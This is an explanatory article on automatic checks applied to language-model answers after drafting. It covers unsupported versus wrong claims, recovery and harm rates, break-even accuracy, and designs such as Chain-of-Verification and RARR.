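# Automatic checking of language model answers after drafting: unsupported claims removed, errors introduced, and how to measure both

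## What a check after the draft is, and what to count

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Given a question, sometimes with documents or search results attached, it writes an answer. Many products send that answer straight to the user, while others run an automatic check first. The draft is the answer before any check, and a check is any automatic step that runs after the draft is complete and may change what the user receives.

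A check usually has two parts. The checker judges whether a claim in the draft is supported, and if it isn't, the reviser rewrites it, deletes it or attaches a warning. One model can do both, and it can be the same model that wrote the draft.

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant how long she has to return a coat, and the draft gives 60 days. The checker finds 30 days on the shop's returns page, so the reviser replaces the number, and the customer sees "30 days" whether or not the page is current. The check has removed an error if the page is current, but it has turned a correct answer into a wrong one if the shop moved to 60 days last week and nobody updated the page.

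### Why a draft goes beyond its evidence

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace unsupported statements to both of the broad stages of language model training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns the statistical distribution of its training text. It can learn spelling from patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the model has no basis for an answer unless it has seen enough examples of that particular fact. For such arbitrary facts, they derive that the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of the birthdays wrong, even when the training text contains no mistakes.

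The second stage, post-training, could teach the model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, but most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance even when the guess is unlikely to be right. Kalai and his co-authors asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

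Supplying documents reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three assistants on answering from supplied documents and found that 12 of 40 answers contained at least one hallucination, a loose term for both invented and false statements. Models also don't always use a source available to them. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave models small tables with one decisive cell missing, told them that missing meant unknown, and offered a single lookup that would fill the gap. Qwen3-32B gave a definite answer without sufficient evidence in 33 of 512 responses, while a Gemma 4 model used the lookup all 512 times. Newer models make fewer factual errors, but developers still measure them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial drop in errors from the preceding model on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake.

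### Unsupported and wrong are different faults

An unsupported claim goes beyond the evidence available to the model, even if it is true. A wrong claim is false by the reference standard (whatever the evaluator has fixed as the truth for that question), even if some source seems to support it. A claim can be unsupported, wrong, both or neither. *The Polite Liar* (2025) uses the example of a model that tells a customer "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to tracking data. That claim is unsupported, but it is correct if the package does arrive on Tuesday.

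| "Your package arrives Tuesday" | Correct: it comes on Tuesday | Wrong: it comes on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | The model had the current tracking page, which listed Tuesday. | The model had a tracking page that the carrier had not updated since a delay. The claim faithfully repeats an outdated source. |
| **Unsupported** | The model had no tracking data. The answer is right by luck. | The model had no tracking data, and the guess failed. |

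Even a careful checker can approve a wrong answer if the source is outdated. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office and a question about who holds it today. Copying the name from the passage is faithful but wrong, while supplying the newer name from memory is correct but not supported by the passage. If the question instead asks who held the office according to the document, the older name is correct. An evaluator therefore has to set the reference standard before scoring.

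A checker in a running system has evidence but no answer key. Bronder's detection rule works without one. A separate program tries every permitted value in the missing cell, without using the hidden value, and computes the correct answer for each. If the answers differ, the visible table doesn't determine the answer, so any definite answer is unsupported. In one experiment with 64 cases, the program caught 21 unsupported answers, of which ten were wrong and eleven were right by accident.

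What a check does with a flagged answer matters as much as flagging it. In those eleven cases, Bronder's check fetched the missing value and kept the answer, now with support. A check that deleted unsupported answers would have removed eleven correct ones.

Evidence can also contradict a claim, which is worse than failing to cover it. *EvidenceRL* (2026) sorts answers by correctness and level of support (grounded, weak or contradicted), using the score of a model that estimates whether a passage implies a statement. It uses "Lucky Guess" only for a correct answer that the evidence contradicts, which is narrower than the term's meaning in the package example. It also reports the share of correct answers that the evidence supports, which ordinary accuracy doesn't measure.

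The choice of definition can change a published rate considerably. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, examined eight systems that retrieve passages of law and generate answers from them. For one system, which paired the retriever E5 with GPT-5 on questions about the European data protection regulation (GDPR), 5.6% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, but only 1.5% were contradicted. The rates for contradicted claims alone need some caution, because on the French-language civil code, five of the eight systems have a higher rate of contradicted claims than of unsupported and contradicted claims combined. That would be impossible if both rates rested on the same comparison, so they probably do not.

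### Four outcomes and three rates

To evaluate a check, someone scores the draft and the checked answer against the same reference standard. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, sets out the four possible results. An answer can stay correct or stay wrong. It can also go from wrong to correct, which is a fix, or make a correct-to-wrong change. Three quantities follow from the counts:

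- **Net error reduction** = (fixes − correct-to-wrong changes) ÷ all cases
- **Recovery rate, R** = fixes ÷ cases that were wrong in the draft
- **Harm rate, H** = correct-to-wrong changes ÷ cases that were correct in the draft

Net error reduction is calculated over all the answers, R over only those that needed correction, and H over only those that did not. The balance between R and H therefore also depends on how accurate the drafts were.

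In an invented set of 100 draft answers, 70 are correct and 30 are wrong. A light check of these drafts intervenes less often than a heavy one.

| | Light check | Heavy check |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed correct | 68 | 56 |
| Correct-to-wrong change | 2 | 14 |
| Fix | 12 | 24 |
| Stayed wrong | 18 | 6 |
| Correct after the check | 80 | 80 |
| Net error reduction | (12 − 2) ÷ 100 = 10% | (24 − 14) ÷ 100 = 10% |
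| Recovery rate, R | 12 ÷ 30 = 40% | 24 ÷ 30 = 80% |
| Harm rate, H | 2 ÷ 70 = 2.9% | 14 ÷ 70 = 20% |

Both checks raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, so they would look equivalent if only accuracy were reported. The heavy check corrects twice as many errors as the light check, but it also makes one in five correct answers wrong, seven times as many as the light check does.

Which check is better depends on how much a new error matters relative to a fix. Zhang expresses this with a weight, λ, the number of fixes needed to offset one correct-to-wrong change. The light check is then worth 12 − 2λ and the heavy check 24 − 14λ, so they tie when λ is 1. When λ is 2, the light check is worth 8 and the heavy check −4, which is worse than no check. A weight above 1 is easy to defend where users act on answers that the check has made wrong, but λ can't be derived from the counts.

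The same problem appears in real results. Zhang had models reconsider their own answers without any new evidence. On 1,319 school arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B made 381 fixes and 44 correct-to-wrong changes, a net gain of 25.5 percentage points. But only 230 of its drafts had been correct, so its harm rate was 19.1%. The raw number of new errors can hide differences in harm rate. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B also made 44 correct-to-wrong changes on the same problems, but its harm rate was 4.2% because 1,049 of its drafts had been correct.

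A net change close to zero is just as ambiguous. OLMo-3-7B had 533 correct answers before and after revision because revision didn't change whether any answer was correct. The net change for Phi-4-reasoning-plus was also small, from 1,220 correct answers to 1,216, but revision fixed 27 wrong answers and made 31 correct ones wrong.

If a check can withhold answers, the evaluation also needs a rule for scoring withheld answers, which are neither correct nor wrong. Zhang scores missing answers as wrong and keeps them in the denominator. Under that rule, withholding a correct answer counts as a correct-to-wrong change, and withholding a wrong one leaves the score unchanged. An evaluator who prefers a missing answer to a wrong one can choose another rule but has to state it, because the choice of rule alone can change whether the measured effect is positive or negative.

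### A claim, an answer or a run

All these counts depend on whether the evaluator treats each claim or each answer as one case. A claim is a single statement that someone can verify on its own, and an answer may contain dozens. The evaluator can report the share of claims that are wrong or unsupported (claim level) or the share of answers that contain at least one such claim (answer level).

The share of claims that are faulty can be much lower than the share of answers that contain a faulty claim. In the study by Das and colleagues, 1.5% of the claims made by GPT-5 with the keyword retriever BM25 on the GDPR questions were unsupported or contradicted, yet 20.1% of the answers contained at least one such claim. This difference is mostly due to the length of the answers, which averaged about 18 claims. If each claim independently had a 1.5% chance of being faulty, about 24% of 18-claim answers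 would contain a fault (1 − 0.985^18). The observed figure is a little lower, which suggests that faults cluster somewhat in the same answers.

Longer answers can reverse the ranking of two models. With the same retriever and questions, GPT-4 had a lower claim-level rate than the open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B (2.9% against 3.4%) but a higher answer-level rate (30.9% against 20.1%), because it wrote more claims per answer.

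OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* attributes the gap between the claim and response error rates to the number of claims in most responses, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports both rates. Even so, the two rates are not always directly comparable. In a chart of its 2025 models, OpenAI reported that 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect and 22.0% of its responses had an error, compared with 4.5% and 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking. The response rates count only major errors, which helps explain why gpt-5-thinking's two rates are so close.

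The measured effect of a check depends on whether errors are counted by claim or by answer. Suppose a draft contains four unsupported claims and the check removes three. A claim-level count shows three of the four errors removed, while an answer-level count shows no improvement because the answer still contains an error. Answers with this many errors do occur. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, the affected answers from Google's Gemini contained four hallucinations on average. Conversely, if a draft has 18 correct claims and the reviser makes one of them wrong, an answer-level count records a correct-to-wrong change, although the other 17 claims are still correct.

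Claim-level counting has its own weakness, because a check can change the number of claims. Huang points out that a model that drops difficult statements raises the supported share of the remaining claims but conveys less. For example, if a draft has eight correct claims and two wrong ones, a check that deletes both wrong claims and three correct ones raises the share of correct claims from 80% to 100%. But its retention, the share of the draft's correct claims that survive the check, is only five out of eight. A reviser can also add claims that have no counterpart in the draft. These fit none of the four outcomes, so an evaluator has to count them separately.

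The smallest unit for a comparison over time is one run of a question. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a sound draft on one run and an unsupported one on the next. Bronder ran each of 256 prompts twice with different random seeds, the numbers that fix those random choices. Thirty-one prompts produced an unsupported answer, 29 of them under only one seed. Labeling those 29 as questions the model cannot handle would be misleading.

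The before-and-after comparison has to use the draft and the checked answer from the same run. If an evaluator generates a new draft for the "after" side, some answers will change from wrong to correct or from correct to wrong even if the check does nothing.

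## How initial accuracy decides whether a check helps

A check can fix only drafts that are wrong, and it can break only drafts that are correct. If most drafts are already correct, it has few chances to help and many chances to do harm. Let A be the accuracy of the drafts, the share that is correct before the check runs. Wrong drafts then make up 1 − A of all cases, and the check fixes a share R of them. Correct drafts make up A of all cases, and the check breaks a share H of those. Subtracting the new errors from the fixes gives the net change in accuracy:

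**Net change = (1 − A)R − A × H**

This is the same quantity as the net error reduction defined earlier, so it holds exactly for any set of answers that someone has scored before and after the check. Setting it to zero gives the break-even accuracy:

**Break-even accuracy = R ÷ (R + H)**

A check raises accuracy when draft accuracy is below the break-even point and lowers it when draft accuracy is above. The invented light and heavy checks from the previous section both gained 10 points on drafts that were 70% correct, but the light check breaks even at 93% and the heavy check at 80%. If each check's R and H stayed the same on drafts that are 90% correct, the light check would still gain 1.4 points, while the heavy check would lose 10.

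Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes the same condition as a ratio. The check helps only if R is more than A ÷ (1 − A) times H. That multiplier is 3 when the drafts are 75% correct and 19 when they are 95% correct. At 95%, a check with a harm rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, therefore lowers accuracy even if it fixes every error.

### An example with measured rates

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced CorrectBench, a benchmark for methods that correct a model's answers. They measured R and H, which they call the correction rate and misjudgment rate, for two methods run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Chain-of-Verification, the model questions its own draft without outside help, while RARR looks for outside evidence. The rates below combine three hard tasks, and the last two columns are calculated from the formulas.

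| | R | H | Break-even accuracy | Net change if drafts are 95% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Verification | 40.8% | 7.5% | 84% | −5.1 points |
| RARR | 47.1% | 4.5% | 91% | −1.9 points |

Both methods fix a far larger share of the wrong answers than they break of the correct ones, but at 95% initial accuracy both would still break more answers than they fix. Chain-of-Verification would do so even if it fixed every wrong answer, because it breaks more than 5.3% of the correct ones.

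The 95% column is only an illustration, because Tie and colleagues did not measure these rates on drafts that accurate. Both rates also change with the model and the task, and their separate figures for each task show how much. The next table combines those figures with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own accuracy on GPQA (difficult science questions), AQUA (mathematics problems) and HotpotQA (questions that require several facts).

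| Task | Accuracy of drafts | Chain-of-Verification: break-even | Net change | RARR: break-even | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.3% | 80% | +18.8 | 85% | +19.0 |
| AQUA | 81.3% | 82% | +0.2 | 92% | +5.7 |
| HotpotQA | 88.3% | 89% | +0.2 | 92% | +2.0 |

Chain-of-Verification fixed 52.1% of the errors on HotpotQA and only 31.6% on GPQA, yet it would raise accuracy by just 0.2 points on HotpotQA and by nearly 19 points on GPQA. The gain is larger on GPQA because two thirds of the drafts there were wrong, compared with about one in nine on HotpotQA. With roughly 100 questions per dataset, the 0.2-point gain can't be distinguished from zero. These net changes are calculated, and they are approximate because the rates come from correcting several models' answers but are applied to Claude's own accuracy.

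Averages across models and methods in the same study follow the same pattern. On GPQA, where 18.6% of answers were correct at the start, accuracy rose by an average of 12.7 points. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, 86.5% were correct at the start, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points. However, large losses from two methods account for that fall, and the other methods gained between 0.5 and 5.8 points.

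### Detection, repair and false alarms

If the reviser changes only answers that the checker has flagged, R and H each split into two factors:

- **R = detection rate × repair rate.** The checker has to flag a wrong answer, and the reviser then has to replace it with a correct one.
- **H = false-alarm rate × damage rate.** The checker has to flag a correct answer, and the rewrite then has to make it wrong.

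Suppose a checker flags 60% of wrong drafts and the reviser repairs half of those, so R is 30%. The checker also flags 10% of correct drafts, and rewriting breaks 40% of those, so H is 4%. The break-even accuracy is then 88%, and if 95% of drafts are correct, the check lowers accuracy by 2.3 points. If every attempted repair succeeded, R would double to 60%, but the check would still lower accuracy by 0.8 points. Halving the false alarms instead would reduce H to 2% and the loss to 0.4 points. Either change raises the break-even accuracy to 94%, because break-even depends only on the ratio of R to H. When drafts are more accurate than that, halving H helps more than doubling R.

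The detection rate in this calculation must be measured on the check as it actually runs. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked models in one prompt whether their solution was correct and in another to verify and correct it. Claude 3 Haiku recognized only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions but corrected 43, so it corrected some that it had not recognized. The correction prompt probably led it to solve some problems again without first identifying an error. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognized 137 of its 168 wrong solutions and corrected 45. A separate detection test would therefore have predicted the wrong order of the two models' recovery rates.

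### Why measured rates do not transfer freely

The break-even formula can give the wrong answer for a more accurate model if R and H were measured on a different one, because these rates often change between models. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 11 models the same questions a second time and measured how many correct answers they kept and how many wrong answers they corrected. Three of their results on GSM8K show different combinations of A, R and H.

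| Model | Accuracy before | R | H | Break-even accuracy | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 84% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 88% | 92.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7% | 7.5% | 0.1% | 99% | 95.9% |

GPT-4 Turbo changed a smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones than Llama3-8B did, but it lost accuracy because it had so few errors to fix. Qwen2.5-72B was even more accurate at the start and still gained slightly, because it almost never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. All three are older models, but the same arithmetic applies to newer ones.

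The recovery rate may fall as models improve. In Li's experiment, DeepSeek-Chat solved 94% of the problems and corrected 17% of its errors (5 of 30). GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 66% and corrected 27% of its errors, and Claude 3 Haiku solved 70% and corrected 29%. Li suggests that the errors stronger models still make are deeper. When the models classified their own errors, 62% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's were slips in calculation, while most of DeepSeek-Chat's came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly about it. With only 30 errors, DeepSeek-Chat's true recovery rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, so the experiment doesn't establish that recovery falls as models improve. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites separate evidence that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect. If that holds in general, a break-even accuracy measured on a weak model is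 too optimistic for a strong one.

The rates also depend on the wording of the check. Yang and colleagues tested one prompt that encouraged Llama3-8B to look for faults in its answer and another that encouraged it to be confident. Averaged over three datasets, the fault-finding prompt fixed 48.7% of wrong answers but broke 32.2% of correct ones, so it lowers overall accuracy when more than about 60% of the initial answers are correct. The confidence prompt fixed only 14.6% and broke 3.8%, which raises this break-even point to about 79%.

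Extra material can also raise the harm rate. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that had already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them without extra material and 100 when it also received material written by a second model, Mistral. The programs, instructions and tests were the same in both conditions. Because every program worked at the start, the experiment measures only the harm rate and can't show whether the material would have helped with broken programs.

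Low initial accuracy does not guarantee a gain either. In another of Reitich's experiments, one model chose between two candidate answers to each of 1,319 GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose from 77.7% to 80.4% on problems of one to three sentences, but fell from 53.7% to 51.5% on problems of six or more. The longest problems had the most room for improvement, but their estimated recovery rate was only 4%, against a harm rate of 7.5%. This is weak evidence about long problems, because that group had only 134 problems and Reitich chose sentence count after trying six features. The result does show that a builder needs to measure A, R and H on the same kind of question.

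When a report gives only accuracy before and after the check, a reader can sometimes narrow down the recovery rate R or the harm rate H. Reitich does this for an earlier result in which GPT-4 reconsidered its answers to 200 GSM8K problems and went from 191 correct to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so the check fixed between 0 and 9. Because the total fell by eight, it must have made eight more correct answers wrong than it fixed, which is between 8 and 17. H is therefore between 4.2% and 8.9%, but R could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

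### Repeated rounds

Some systems send the checked answer through the same check again. The simplest model of this is a two-state Markov chain, in which every answer is either correct or wrong and moves between the two states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. A wrong answer becomes correct with probability R, and a correct answer becomes wrong with probability H. If accuracy before a round is A, accuracy after it is

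**A(1 − H) + (1 − A)R**

Accuracy stops changing when fixes and new errors cancel out, which happens at R ÷ (R + H). This is the break-even accuracy for a single round, and repeated rounds bring accuracy closer to it. Each round multiplies the distance from that level by 1 − R − H. With the overall rates for Chain-of-Verification, that factor is 0.517, so each round roughly halves the distance.

| Rounds | Drafts 60% correct | Drafts 95% correct |
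|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 71.8% | 89.9% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 81.1% | 85.9% |
| Limit | 84.5% | 84.5% |

Repeating the check raises the accuracy of weak drafts and lowers the accuracy of strong ones until the two are equally accurate. If the check never makes a correct answer wrong (H = 0) but sometimes corrects a wrong one (R > 0), accuracy approaches 100%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this model and tested it with eight language models and eight datasets. They estimated the rates from one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely followed the measured curves. They also artificially set the initial accuracy of Llama3-8B to values from 0% to 100%, and accuracy converged to the same level each time. The predictions also held for the case without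 harm, but they created that case by stopping revision as soon as an answer matched the answer key, which a deployed system doesn't have.

The model depends on R and H staying constant from round to round. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, they were nearly constant for Llama3-8B, which saw only its latest answer and received no outside feedback. But there is reason to expect R to fall in general, because the easy errors are fixed first. Suppose 50 of 100 wrong answers each have an 80% chance of being fixed in any round, and the other 50 can never be fixed. The first round fixes about 40, so R is about 40%. Only 10 of the remaining 60 are fixable, so the next round fixes about 8 and R drops to about 13%.

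Results on programming tasks fit this explanation. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* followed GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through up to ten attempts to repair their own programs. The first repair attempt produced 53% of the total gain. A constant recovery rate would also make the first attempt the most productive, but it fits less well with the programs that never recovered, because in about 38% of those cases the model wrote the same wrong program ten times. Failed programs were also 36 times as likely to recover if another of the model's initial attempts at the same task had passed.

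H can also change. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models kept the answers they judged correct and sent the others back for correction. Over the rounds, they became worse at recognizing correct answers and sent more of them back, so correction broke more answers than it fixed. A forecast based on the first round would have been too favorable.

Chaining different checks raises a similar problem, because the second check may work differently on an answer that the first has changed. Reitich compared the measured result of a two-step chain with a prediction made by multiplying the rates of the separate steps. The average discrepancy was small, but for one group of tasks a predicted probability was off by 13 percentage points. Measuring the effect of several rounds or steps therefore requires scoring the final answers directly.

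Liu and Meng's *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* uses the break-even condition as a stopping rule: correction continues only while R ÷ H is greater than A ÷ (1 − A). Among the models they tested, only those with a harm rate below about 0.5% avoided losing accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gained 0.6 points, while GPT-5 lost accuracy. The 0.5% boundary is specific to their models and datasets, since Llama3-8B gained seven points in the table above with a harm rate of 8.3%. Telling GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before revising it cut its harm rate from 2% to 0% and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A harm rate of 2% can lower accuracy by at most two points in a single round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds.

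### When a new error costs more than a fix is worth

So far, one new error has canceled out one fix. If a new error costs as much as k fixes (the weight that Zhang writes as λ), the value of the check per answer is (1 − A)R − kAH, and the break-even accuracy becomes

**R ÷ (R + kH)**

The effect on the two CorrectBench methods is large:

| Cost of one new error | Chain-of-Verification: break-even | RARR: break-even |
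|---|---|---|
| Half a fix (k = 0.5) | 92% | 95% |
| One fix (k = 1) | 84% | 91% |
| Two fixes (k = 2) | 73% | 84% |
| Five fixes (k = 5) | 52% | 68% |
| Ten fixes (k = 10) | 35% | 51% |

A k below 1 makes sense if the check mostly catches serious errors and introduces trivial ones. A medical check that corrects misspelled drug names but occasionally alters a correct dose would need a k far above 1. When the consequences of errors differ this much, a single average may obscure the rare change that matters most.

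Zhang also includes the cost of running the revision. If that cost equals the value of c fixes per answer, the break-even accuracy falls to (R − c) ÷ (R + kH). For example, if checking 100 answers costs as much as two fixes are worth, c is 0.02, and the break-even accuracy for Chain-of-Verification with k = 1 drops from 84% to 80%. A system can reduce this cost by checking only the drafts most likely to be wrong; A is then the accuracy of those drafts alone.

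### Small harm rates in long answers

The same formulas apply to claims, with A as the share of correct claims. But small harm rates add up over a long answer, just as small error rates do. If a check independently breaks 1% of correct claims, it damages about 18% of answers with 20 correct claims (1 − 0.99^20). At 0.1% per claim, it damages 2% of answers, and at 5%, 64%. If the broken claims cluster in the same answers, the check damages fewer answers but breaks more claims in each.

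A small loss in accuracy per claim can also become a larger loss per answer. A check that fixes half of all wrong claims and breaks 1% of correct ones breaks even when 98% of the draft's claims are correct. If 99% are correct, the check lowers that share to 98.5%. With 20 independent claims per answer, the share of answers without any error then falls from 82% to 74%.

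## How automatic checks are built

A check's recovery and harm rates depend on several steps, each of which can fail separately. A check that looks for evidence usually splits the draft into single claims, rewrites each one so it makes sense alone, finds evidence, gives a verdict on each claim and revises the text. It then checks again or stops.

Suppose a visitor asks about the old lighthouse at Port Ellery, an invented harbor town that also has a newer lighthouse on its pier. The draft reads: "The lighthouse opened in 1874. It is 31 meters tall, and its lamp came from Birmingham." The old tower is in fact 34 meters tall. If every step works, the three claims go through the check like this:

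| Step | Year | Height | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | It opened in 1874. | It is 31 meters tall. | Its lamp came from Birmingham. |
| Make understandable alone | The old lighthouse at Port Ellery opened in 1874. | The old lighthouse at Port Ellery is 31 meters tall. | The lamp of the old lighthouse at Port Ellery came from Birmingham. |
| Find evidence | The town museum's page gives 1874. | The same page gives 34 meters. | No page mentions the lamp. |
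| Verdict | Supported | Refuted | Cannot tell |
| Revise | Keep | Change to 34 meters | Delete, flag or keep |

### Splitting the draft and restoring context

*Stick to What You Know* (2026) splits text using a common method, in which ordinary software cuts the text into sentences and a language model extracts the claims from each one. The model may fail to separate two claims. If it left the year and the lamp in one claim, the checker might find the year on the museum page and accept the lamp as well. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this pattern repeatedly in its error analysis.

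The model can also change the meaning, for instance by turning "opened in 1874" into "construction began in 1874". In a hand check of 120 text segments, *VetScore* (2026) found problems in 11. Five had a slightly changed meaning, three were not fully split, two contained an unresolved reference such as a pronoun, and one produced an uninformative claim. Most of these problems were minor, and correcting them barely changed the final scores.

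The second step replaces words such as "it" that make no sense outside the draft. "The Port Ellery lighthouse" is too vague here, because a search could return the much shorter lighthouse on the pier, and even a correct height would then be rejected. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict, so the claim needs the word "old" but not the name of the county. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers compared 410 extracted claims with the 15 answers they came from. Only one claim misstated its answer, but 13 were unclear without context, almost one per answer.

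Splitting a statement into separate claims can lose the link between them. "The lighthouse closed because ships stopped calling" splits into the claims that the lighthouse closed and that ships stopped calling, which could both be true even if the "because" is false. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees splitting preserves truth. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) therefore uses the separate claims to search for evidence but scores that evidence against the full statement.

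### Finding evidence and giving a verdict

The third step turns each claim into a search, and the wording of the search affects the result. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a draft that says California produces the most peaches. A search for the draft's own sentence found an article that repeated the claim, while the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article naming South Carolina.

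*CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026) puts the draft's answer into some of its search queries, because a page about that answer may disprove it. When a draft named the wrong winner of an oceanography award, these searches found a list with the right one. It also searches for the question alone, so that not every search depends on the draft.

Some claims can't be checked against the available sources. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) automatically labels claims about an individual patient as unverifiable because general treatment guidelines can't confirm them.

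The checker then compares each claim with its evidence. The museum page does not mention the lamp, which is not evidence against the claim about Birmingham, so the right verdict is "cannot tell". A checker that compares only numbers can also flag a correct claim as wrong. If the tower really were 31 meters tall and the page gave 34 meters as the height of the light above the sea, the checker would replace a correct figure with a wrong one.

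The reported score depends on how an evaluator counts claims judged "cannot tell". *Stick to What You Know* leaves them out when calculating the share of claims that are supported. That rule gives the lighthouse draft a score of one half, whereas counting all three of its claims gives one third.

*RAC* (Li and Flanigan, 2025) traced the errors in 100 checked answers to the step that caused them. Ninety answers had no error at any step. Retrieval caused four errors, verdicts two, and splitting one. In two answers the reviser failed to correct an error, and in one the check introduced a new error. Ten errors are too few to rank the steps reliably, but they show that a good verdict model can't make up for poor evidence.

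### Revising, then checking again or stopping

A model with too much freedom to revise may correct one detail, such as a height, and also alter another, such as a year. The instructions in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026) allow the model to reexamine only flagged claims. It must correct those that the input contradicts, keep those that the input supports, and remove those it can neither verify nor replace. It may not add facts, and it may edit the rest of the text only as far as needed to keep it coherent.

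A narrow edit can leave a contradiction. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the draft stated that Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand and could therefore count to five on one hand. The reviser corrected the number of fingers to four but left the claim about counting to five unchanged.

The revised answer may contain new claims, so a second round has to split it into claims again. The cardiology pipeline does this for up to three rounds and stops as soon as no claim is refuted. Unsupported claims can therefore pass, as the lamp claim would, because nothing refutes it.

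*EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) checks each sentence before the model writes the next one, so that an early error can't lead to later ones. The original version therefore runs during drafting, but Li and Flanigan adapted it to check finished drafts for their comparison.

### Chain-of-Verification: separate questions

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses the same model for every step and no outside source. The model writes a draft, plans questions that test the draft's facts, answers them and uses those answers to write a final version.

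In the simplest variant, the model plans and answers the questions in one prompt that includes the draft, so it can copy its own mistake. In the "factored" variant, the model answers each question in a separate prompt that contains neither the draft nor the other questions. For example, it would answer "How tall is the old lighthouse at Port Ellery?" without seeing the draft's "31 meters".

Checking a draft with separate questions can help because models often answer a narrow question better than a broad one. When Llama 65B listed people with a given profession and birthplace, only about 17% of the names were correct, but it answered about 70% of the separate questions about those names correctly. Open questions also worked better than yes/no questions in the factored variant. In examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes/no question contained.

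However, hiding the draft doesn't give the model new knowledge. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), models answered medical image questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers. In 79% of cases, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it.

Another variant, "factor+revise", adds a prompt for each question to compare the new answer with the draft. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' example, the draft dates the US annexation of Texas to 1845, and the model's new answer is that Texas seceded from Mexico in 1836. The comparison is supposed to detect an inconsistency, but the dates are for different events and both are right, so flagging the draft would be a false alarm.

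### RARR: search, agreement test, small edit

RARR adds outside evidence and tries to preserve the draft. A language model writes questions that cover the whole text, and the system sends each one to a search engine. It takes four-sentence passages from the top five pages and keeps the most relevant one.

An agreement test then compares the answers that the draft and the passage imply. An edit model changes the text only if the answers differ, and it first identifies the words that need changing. A fixed rule rejects edits of more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the original text. The system repeats this for each question, starting from the latest version of the text, and supplies up to five passages as a record of its evidence.

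The agreement test prevents needless edits. Without it, the editor replaced ocean currents with ballast water in a statement about how a starfish reached the Great Barrier Reef, because the retrieved passage described ballast water as a common route for invasive species in general. Even with the test, misleading evidence can cause errors. For example, RARR changed a television series' original network from NBC to MeTV, a channel that only showed reruns.

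### Retrieval Augmented Correction: one search for the whole answer

Retrieval Augmented Correction (RAC) searches once, using the user's question, and checks every claim against the same documents. If the model wrote the draft without documents, RAC sends every claim to the correction step. If the model had documents, RAC first labels each claim "True", "False" or "Not Mentioned" and corrects only the false ones. Li and Flanigan added the labeling step because drafts written with documents are mostly correct, and correcting every claim introduced new errors. A final prompt revises the draft using the resulting list of claims.

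Claims that the retrieved documents don't mention stay in the answer, because removing them gave worse results in early experiments. A single search takes little compute but may miss details. For example, a search for an old lighthouse could find a museum's page but miss a specialist page about the lighthouse's lamp.

### FactCorrector: a probability graph and an acceptance rule

RARR checks the draft against one passage at a time. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) instead combines all the evidence in a graph. Each claim and each retrieved passage is a node that can be true or false. A claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true, while a passage from a reliable source starts at, for example, 0.99. A language model estimates whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim and how certain that relation is. Passages can also support or contradict one another.

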